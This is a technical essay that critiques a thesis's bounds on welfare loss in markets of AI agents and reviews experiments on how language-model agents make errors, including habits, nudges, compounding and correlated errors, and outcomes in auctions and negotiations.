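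The claimed minimum loss has a different flaw. Guo assumes that each agent errs with probability at least ε, but the definition makes ε only an upper limit. In the market Guo constructs, each agent's error can spoil the assignment of one task worth V_max. With ten agents, a competence gap of 0.5 and an error rate of exactly 0.157, the loss would be 10 × 0.157 × 0.5 = 0.785 times V_max. Agents that never err also satisfy the definition, and they lose nothing in this market. The construction therefore gives an example of a large loss but doesn't prove that every market without a mechanism has one.

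### The bound with both safeguards

For the market with both safeguards, Guo bounds the chance that any agent misreports by n × ε and the chance that any forged proof succeeds by m × e^−κ. This gives

expected loss ≤ V_max × (nε + m e^−κ),

which Guo then rewrites as proportional to (ε + e^−κ) × V_max. The rewriting drops n and m. That is legitimate if the market has a fixed size, but the bounds it is compared with grow with n and m. With ten agents and ε = 0.157, the derived misreporting term is 1.57 times V_max, not 0.157 times. With 100 agents it is 15.7 times V_max.

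The misreporting term is thus nεV_max, the same size as in the market without a mechanism. Only the verification term is exponentially small. So the theorem supports the claim that verification can nearly eliminate the loss from substituted computation, but not the claim that adding a mechanism reduces the loss from misreporting.

This explains why the thesis gives two incompatible figures for the combined loss. Guo puts it at about 0.16 times V_max in one place and at less than 10^−36 times V_max in others. A sum that includes ε = 0.16 can't be smaller than 0.16. The smaller figure fits the verification term alone, which is about 3 × 10^−37 for 100 tasks and a forgery chance of 2^−128, the value Guo uses in calculations instead of e^−128.

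Even this figure depends on the strength of the proof system. Guo's appendix bounds the chance of a successful forgery by a sum that includes Q × 2^(−κ/2), where Q is the number of hash computations an attacker can try. For κ = 128 and Q = 2^60, this term is 2^−4, or about 6%, whereas Guo gives the total as at most 2^−60. κ would have to be 240 for the term to fall to 2^−60. The real chance of forgery may be far below 6%, but this bound doesn't establish that.

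V_max also has two meanings. In the definition of the market it is the highest value of a single task, but in the appendix Guo treats it as the total value of all tasks. The difference matters because one false report can affect many tasks. A generalist that exaggerates its competence everywhere might win 100 tasks worth $100 each and lose $50 on every one. Its total loss would be $5,000, or 50 times the value of a single task.

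The proof also assumes that the market reaches W* whenever nobody errs. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism in which losers pay nothing can guarantee this when more than one good is auctioned, even if a bidder values two goods at the sum of their separate values. In their example, an auction for a bottle of wine precedes one for a violin. A bidder who values the wine at 4 may be outbid for both if she stays in at a price of 3, whereas if she drops out, the others might let her have the violin for nothing. Staying in is therefore not obviously best, because she can't rule out that the later auction depends on what she does now.

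The result carries over to Guo's construction, in which an agent pays for a task as if buying a good and gains V × q from it. Even with one task, the pricing rule can lead the best agent to refuse. An agent with competence q₁ must pay V × q₂/q₁, where q₂ is the competence of the runner-up. For a $100 task with q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.85, the price is $94.44, but the best agent refuses because the task is worth only $90 to it. Welfare then falls by at least $5, although no agent has erred. Accepting avoids a loss only if q₂ is no more than q₁ squared, but Guo states that accepting never loses money. The mechanism must also know the competences it is supposed to elicit before it can set the price.

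### Verifying only some of the tasks

Because proofs are expensive, Guo suggests verifying a random share α of the tasks and gives the bound

expected loss ≤ [ε + (1 − α)Δ + α e^−κ] × V_max.

With ε = 0.16 and Δ = 0.1, Guo states that verifying about 30% of tasks minimises the loss and keeps 92% of the welfare guaranteed by full verification. The formula gives:

| Share verified | Bound on the loss, as a share of V_max | Welfare kept, relative to full verification |
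|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 88% |
| 30% | 0.23 | 92% |
| All | 0.16 | 100% |

The loss falls steadily as α rises, so it is lowest at α = 100%. The 92% is also only a small improvement over verifying nothing, which keeps 88%.

Partial verification can be optimal only if verification has a cost. Suppose verifying every task costs c, as a share of V_max, and verifying a share α costs αc. Each extra unit of α then saves 0.1 and costs c. Verifying everything is best if c is below 0.1, and verifying nothing is best if c is above 0.1, so a linear cost never makes 30% the unique best choice.

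Guo's algorithm does include a cost. When forgery is negligible, its formula for the best share of tasks to verify reduces to 1/(1 + cost), which equals 30% only if the cost is about 2.33. Guo doesn't derive that number, and elsewhere puts the overhead of verification at about 128 times the original computation. If that is the relevant cost, the formula gives 0.8%. The formula also doesn't minimise the expression it is meant to minimise, because full verification makes the numerator, the remaining loss from substitution, practically zero whatever the cost.

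Random checks could work better than the bound implies if they deter cheating. Suppose an agent saves $3 by substituting a cheaper computation and pays a fine if a check catches it. With 30% of tasks checked, any fine above $10 makes honesty the better choice, and agents that respond to the fine would do the unchecked tasks properly too. Guo's algorithm penalises agents that fail a check, but the bound assumes that cheating continues on every unchecked task.

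### A bound that holds

Guo restricts the theorem to a single round and to quasilinear payoffs, where an agent's payoff is the value it receives minus the money it pays. The thesis leaves open whether reputation could replace verification when the same agents and clients meet repeatedly. This substantially limits the claim that both safeguards are necessary, because a client who can recognise bad work afterwards may stop hiring the agent.

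Within a single round, the following assumptions are enough for a valid bound:

- Each agent misreports with probability at most ε over the whole auction.
- One agent's misreport lowers welfare by at most L, whatever the others have done.
- Each task suffers an undetected substitution with probability at most s, which lowers its value by at most Δ × V_max.

Then

expected loss ≤ (W* − W₀) + nεL + m × s × Δ × V_max.

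The sum doesn't require misreports and forged proofs to be independent. Full verification makes s very small if the cryptography is strong enough, while without verification s could be 1.

L depends on how many tasks one report can affect. In a market with ten agents, ε = 0.157 and 100 tasks worth $100 each, suppose the best agent for each task has competence 0.9 and the worst has 0.4. Then W* is $9,000, and a misreport costs at most $50 per task it reassigns.

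| Tasks that one misreport can reassign | L | nεL | Share of W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $78.50 | 0.9% |
| 10 | $500 | $785 | 8.7% |
| 100 | $5,000 | $7,850 | 87% |

The last bound is useless because the market would lose only $5,000 even if every task went to the worst agent. A designer who limits each report's influence to ten tasks cuts the bound tenfold without making the agents more reliable.

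A simpler mechanism may lower ε but raise W* − W₀. Pycia and Troyan show that stricter standards of simplicity leave designers with fewer possible outcomes, and that mechanisms resembling posted prices can't in general give an item to whoever values it most. Suppose two bidders' values for an item differ by g. A clock auction gives the item to the higher-value bidder if neither bidder errs, so its expected loss is at most 2εg. If the seller instead approaches the bidders in random order with a price both would accept, the lower-value bidder gets the item half the time, and the expected loss is g/2 even without errors. The clock auction is therefore better whenever ε is below 0.25, even though it gives the bidders more chances to err.

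## Whether language-model agents err as the model assumes

The bounds on welfare loss need only an upper limit on ε, the probability that an agent takes a wrong action at one decision. The constant-error model also assumes that errors are random, equally likely at every decision and, in most calculations with several agents, independent. Experiments with language models provide evidence against each of these assumptions, although many of the experiments used small or outdated models.

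### Random slips or fixed habits

Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, scored every decision of three language models in five two-player games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker and Liar's Dice. The models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo, have 12 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model played 10,000 hands of every game against each of four opponents. For comparison, the researchers used the CFR+ algorithm to compute a policy very close to equilibrium.

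The reference policy changed its action with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In ten of these, the model's action never changed with the situation. In eight it always did, and in the other 20 it sometimes did. OLMo, for instance, made the same move in Kuhn poker whichever card it held, as long as its seat and options were the same.

A trembling agent errs at random, with the same probability whichever card it holds. Suppose instead that an agent always bets, and that betting is wrong with one of three equally likely cards. Its average error probability is a third, but it errs every time with that card and never with the other two. An opponent who notices this habit can exploit it, but can't predict when a trembling agent will slip.

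The habits depended on the set-up as well as the model. The researchers first set the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks its most likely word and almost never errs at random. Raising it to 0.2 cut the number of combinations with a constant action from 16 to 5, out of 46. Those 46 include eight in which the reference policy didn't vary either. An earlier version of the prompt had produced nearly the opposite result in Kuhn poker, with Mistral ignoring its card and OLMo mostly responding to it.

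Kingston and colleagues also asked the models, in a separate prompt at each decision, what they believed about the opponent's hidden cards or dice. The models' actions were best responses to these stated beliefs 39 to 53% of the time, so their ε measured against those beliefs was 47 to 61%. Random choices would have matched 36 to 38% of the time. If the models knew the right move and only occasionally slipped in carrying it out, the match should have been close to 100%. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, because only the one about beliefs described the opponent as impossible to exploit. The stated beliefs were also less accurate, on average, than those of a player who never updated an initial guess.

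Many of these errors lost little or no payoff. By the reference policy's valuations, 57 to 73% of the models' actions were within 0.01 payoff units of the best one. Counting only actions that lost more than this as errors would put ε at 27 to 43%.

The experiment also uses a tremble for a different purpose. An equilibrium player never makes certain moves, so the equilibrium gives no basis for judging what the opponent holds after such a move. Kingston and colleagues therefore mixed the reference policy with a small chance of every action, which gives every position a positive probability and provides a fixed policy to score against. They opened each hand with scripted moves to reach the positions that follow moves an equilibrium player never makes.

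The researchers measured the distance between a model's policy and this reference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In Liar's Dice, the distance was 0.11 for Qwen, 0.16 for Mistral and 0.86 for OLMo, compared with 0.56 for a random player. The tremble is part of the scoring method and doesn't estimate how often the models err. Unlike Selten, they didn't compute an equilibrium for players who tremble, so the reference isn't a perfect equilibrium.

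Errors can also depend on how the options are presented. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a decision task designed for people. They tested default options, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges optimised with a model of human choice. Weak cues that only slightly shifted people's choices shifted the models' choices much more, sometimes towards better payoffs and sometimes towards worse ones. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, and newer reasoning models were only sometimes as steady as people.

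A nudge changes both the error probability and the error distribution, and the seller may be able to choose the nudge. In the simulated shops of Li, Epperson and colleagues, sales tactics roughly quadrupled the share of wrong purchases. A buyer who assumes that errors are random would miss that most of the extra mistakes probably favour the seller.

### Error rates over the course of a task

The best-known version of a constant error rate for AI agents comes from Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human. The data came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and covered 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes, which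 implies a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

A constant rate also implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) collected the data and found that they were between a sixth and a quarter as long. Agents did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant rate predicts.

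In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls during the task. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord also warned that the data can't show how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time, because two curves that fit about equally well give answers that differ by a factor of 20. Many uses of agents require reliability of around 99%.

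However, a failure rate that falls over time across a set of tasks may still be constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy. The average failure rate in the first minute is 5.5%. After 30 minutes the agent has failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so the average rate among the remaining attempts is 1.5%, although the rate for each kind of task hasn't changed.

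Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are compatible with failure rates that stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, no version of the analysis gave clear evidence of a falling rate. In the main version, the rate rose significantly for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data set. When Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, the rate rose significantly for none of them.

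This reanalysis assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by a given number and adds another. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and Qwen3-8B tried each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one.

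A constant error rate can't explain this. At a constant rate, an agent that gets 24 steps right 87% of the time should get all 48 right about 76% of the time. The model got even the first 24 of the 48 steps right only 72% of the time. The difference came mostly from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens, or word fragments. With the larger gpt-oss-20b, at 48 and 96 steps, the gap was twice as large, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell to about its level in short tasks.

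Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families look up a number in each turn and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't make later turns count as wrong. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors.

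Larger models were no less prone to being affected by their earlier mistakes. Models that reason before they answer were not affected, and they could also carry out far more steps. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

Suppose an agent errs with probability 0.01 per step until its first mistake and 0.05 afterwards. Over 100 steps, it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average. Someone who measured ε only on histories without mistakes would expect one. The bound ε × T × D remains valid if ε is set to 0.05, but it then allows for five mistakes.

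An error rate can differ between runs that start from the same prompt. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, ran 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Mixtral 8x7B at a temperature of 0.1. When the opponent always cooperated, the model's defection rate was close to zero in some games and above 60% in others. An average of 30% would describe neither kind of game, and would hide that the defections came in clusters, which affects the risk of a large loss.

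### Errors that agents share

If two agents answer four-option questions and pick at random among the three wrong options whenever they err, they will give the same wrong answer on about a third of the questions that both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found much more agreement than this between some models. It compared 349 models on one set of test questions, 71 on another and 20 on a task based on résumés. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.9% for two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer.

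Two models that agree on wrong answers have similar error distributions, but they do not necessarily err on the same questions. The models from Google and Writer gave the same answer to almost every question, and both were wrong on about 22% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 5%.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing agents with more accurate ones may therefore lower ε while raising the share of the remaining errors that coincide.

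When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On the legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 75% of the time, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

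When agents gain by making different choices, similarity causes losses. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. Some participants gained by matching the answer of another participant of the same type, and others by giving a different answer.

| Rate at which two participants gave the same answer | People | Two copies of one language model |
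|---|---|---|
| Matching pays | 31% | 72% |
| Differing pays | 4% | 27% |

When the goal was to give different answers, the language models often correctly stated that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing. This pattern was weaker in pairs of different models. Raising the temperature reduced agreement in every condition, which helped when the goal was to differ and hurt when the goal was to match. Models also got better at differing when asked to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random. Random variation is therefore useful in tasks that require different answers, although the constant-error model treats it as a defect.

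Ballestero and colleagues illustrate the effect on welfare with a calculation about hiring. Two firms use AI agents to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. When one agent studies CVs and the other studies letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% when both study the same type of document. Each agent's judgements are equally accurate in both cases, so measuring each agent's ε separately would not reveal the difference.

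### Noise and bias as models improve

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated random errors from systematic ones by asking models the same question at least 30 times. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer has a bias, while one whose answers change from run to run has variance. The researchers used a measure of error that equals the squared bias plus the variance, and they calculated the share due to variance. (Their ε stands for the randomness in a model's prompts and answers, not for an error probability.)

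If a firm tries to reduce errors by having an agent repeat a task and taking a majority vote, the vote can remove only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A vote among several agents has a similar limit.

Across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the variance share rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of its actions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Among attempts at the same question, those that happened to be longer than the median also had a larger variance share, although they were about as accurate. The rise therefore wasn't due only to hard questions taking more reasoning.

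In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more systematic. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models tend to share their mistakes. But on the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy.

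The random errors that the constant-error model describes are thus most prominent in long, hard tasks, where the error rate is also least likely to be constant. Even in those tasks, failures often recur when the task is repeated. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

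### From error rates to welfare losses

Even an accurate error rate can be a poor guide to welfare. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran second-price auctions, where bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, with three bidders who valued the item at 90, 65 and 40. When the bidders used Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid its true value in one of 30 auctions, compared with all 30 when they used Llama 4 Scout. The bidder who valued the item most won every auction, so no social welfare was lost with either model.

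The reason is the large gap between the two highest values. The smaller model's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100, and any bid above 65 wins if the other bidders are truthful. The winner's own bid doesn't affect the price either. With a smaller gap, or a rival who valued the item more, the same bids could have lowered welfare:

| Highest rival value | The agent, whose value is 90, bids 75 | It bids 90 | It bids 100 |
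|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Wins, no loss | Wins, no loss | Wins, no loss |
| 85 | Loses the item, welfare falls by 5 | Wins, no loss | Wins, no loss |
| 95 | Loses the item, no loss of welfare | Loses the item, no loss of welfare | Wins, welfare falls by 5 |

In the actual auctions, the smaller model's ε was 29/30, or 97%. The worst outcome, in which the item goes to the bidder who values it at 40, would have lowered welfare by 50. Their product, 48, is an upper bound on the expected loss, while the observed loss was zero.

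Llama 4 Scout's error rate of zero in the auction did not predict its losses in bargaining. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best division is worth 400 in total, and an even split of both goods is worth 300. Agents running on Llama 4 Scout achieved 71% of the maximum on average when they negotiated freely, counting failed negotiations as zero, and about 83% when they had to exchange offers in a fixed format.

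The rules of a market also determine how much a false report matters. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) matched five agents, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five places, such as jobs or schools. They called a match efficient if no agent could get a better place without another getting a worse one. Under random serial dictatorship, agents take turns in random order, and each gets the highest remaining place on the list it submitted. Almost all agents reported their preferences truthfully under this rule, and at least 99% of the matches were efficient in every setting.

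Truthful reporting is also a dominant strategy under top trading cycles, in which agents in effect trade their priorities with one another. But Gemini's rate of truthful reports was mostly between 70 and 90%. If each of five agents reports truthfully 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five do so in about a third of trials. Yet 80 to 100% of the matches were efficient in most settings, so many false reports probably did no harm. For example, an agent that swaps its third and fourth choices loses nothing if it gets its first. In some job-market settings, however, fewer than half of the matches were efficient. When the models instead negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, the share never exceeded 46%.

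These percentages count efficient matches and don't measure how much the agents lost in the other matches. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured losses directly in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest.

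All groups lost value through delay, including the strongest models, whose ε would be about zero if accepting such a contract were the only error. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before accounting for delay, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75). Liang and Xu estimate that the agents lost 21 to 34% of the surplus to delay, depending on how patient the parties were. The true loss may be smaller, because software can exchange several offers within minutes, and Liang and Xu treat their discount rates as a stress test.

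Counting bad contracts misses this loss because the loss can occur without any single rejection being a clear mistake. In the earlier bound, part of it may belong to W* − W₀, the welfare lost when nobody errs.

### Using a measured error rate as an upper limit

These experiments don't refute the bound ε × D, because its proof doesn't require errors to be random or independent. Suppose a firm tests its agent on a random sample of its real orders. The agent gets 5% of them wrong, and no error can cost more than $1,000. The average loss is then at most about $50 an order, whether the errors are slips, habits or mistakes that every copy of the model makes.

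This defence works as long as the mix of orders stays the same. If the mix can change, the firm would need to use the highest error probability in any situation. For an agent with a fixed habit, ε is 1 in the situations where the habit is wrong, so the bound is D, which the firm knew before testing. The firm can instead define broad classes of situations, such as urgent orders or orders from new suppliers, and measure the error rate in each. The highest of these rates supports a bound for any mix of the classes, provided the mix within each class doesn't change. A seller who learns what misleads the agent can change the mix within a class, so the tests should include the sales tactics that the agent will meet.

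The measurements have to meet several other conditions:

- The tests must cover many different situations and not just repeat a few. A hundred attempts at one order show how often the agent errs on that order but may miss a habit that affects others.
- The agent must work on tasks of realistic length, with its own earlier mistakes still in view. Otherwise the test leaves out the effects that Zhao and Sinha and colleagues found.
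- For a bound on social welfare, the firm also needs L, the largest harm that one error can do to everyone, and W* − W₀.
- To limit the risk of many simultaneous errors, rather than just the average loss, someone must test the agents on the same cases and record how often they fail together.

Such tests require large samples. Showing with 95% confidence that the error probability is at most 1% takes about 300 error-free trials for one class of situations. Showing this for 20 classes at once, with 95% joint confidence, takes about 600 error-free trials in each class, or 12,000 in total.

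Error rates measured on small or old models don't carry over to current ones. Kingston and colleagues restrict their claims to models of the size they tested, and none of the models they tested was trained to reason before answering. The arithmetic experiments used models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, and the auctions used two Llama models that are far less capable than the best current models. Some of the problems have already disappeared in stronger models. Reasoning models didn't show the build-up of errors that Sinha and colleagues found, the strongest negotiators accepted almost no loss-making contracts, and gpt-6-astra erred in only 0.9% of its decisions in the betting games of *GENSTRAT*.

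The dependence of errors on presentation and on one another shows less sign of improvement. Reasoning models resisted nudges inconsistently, and in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A firm that upgrades its agents can expect a lower ε, but it would have to retest whether the agents still fail on the same cases.
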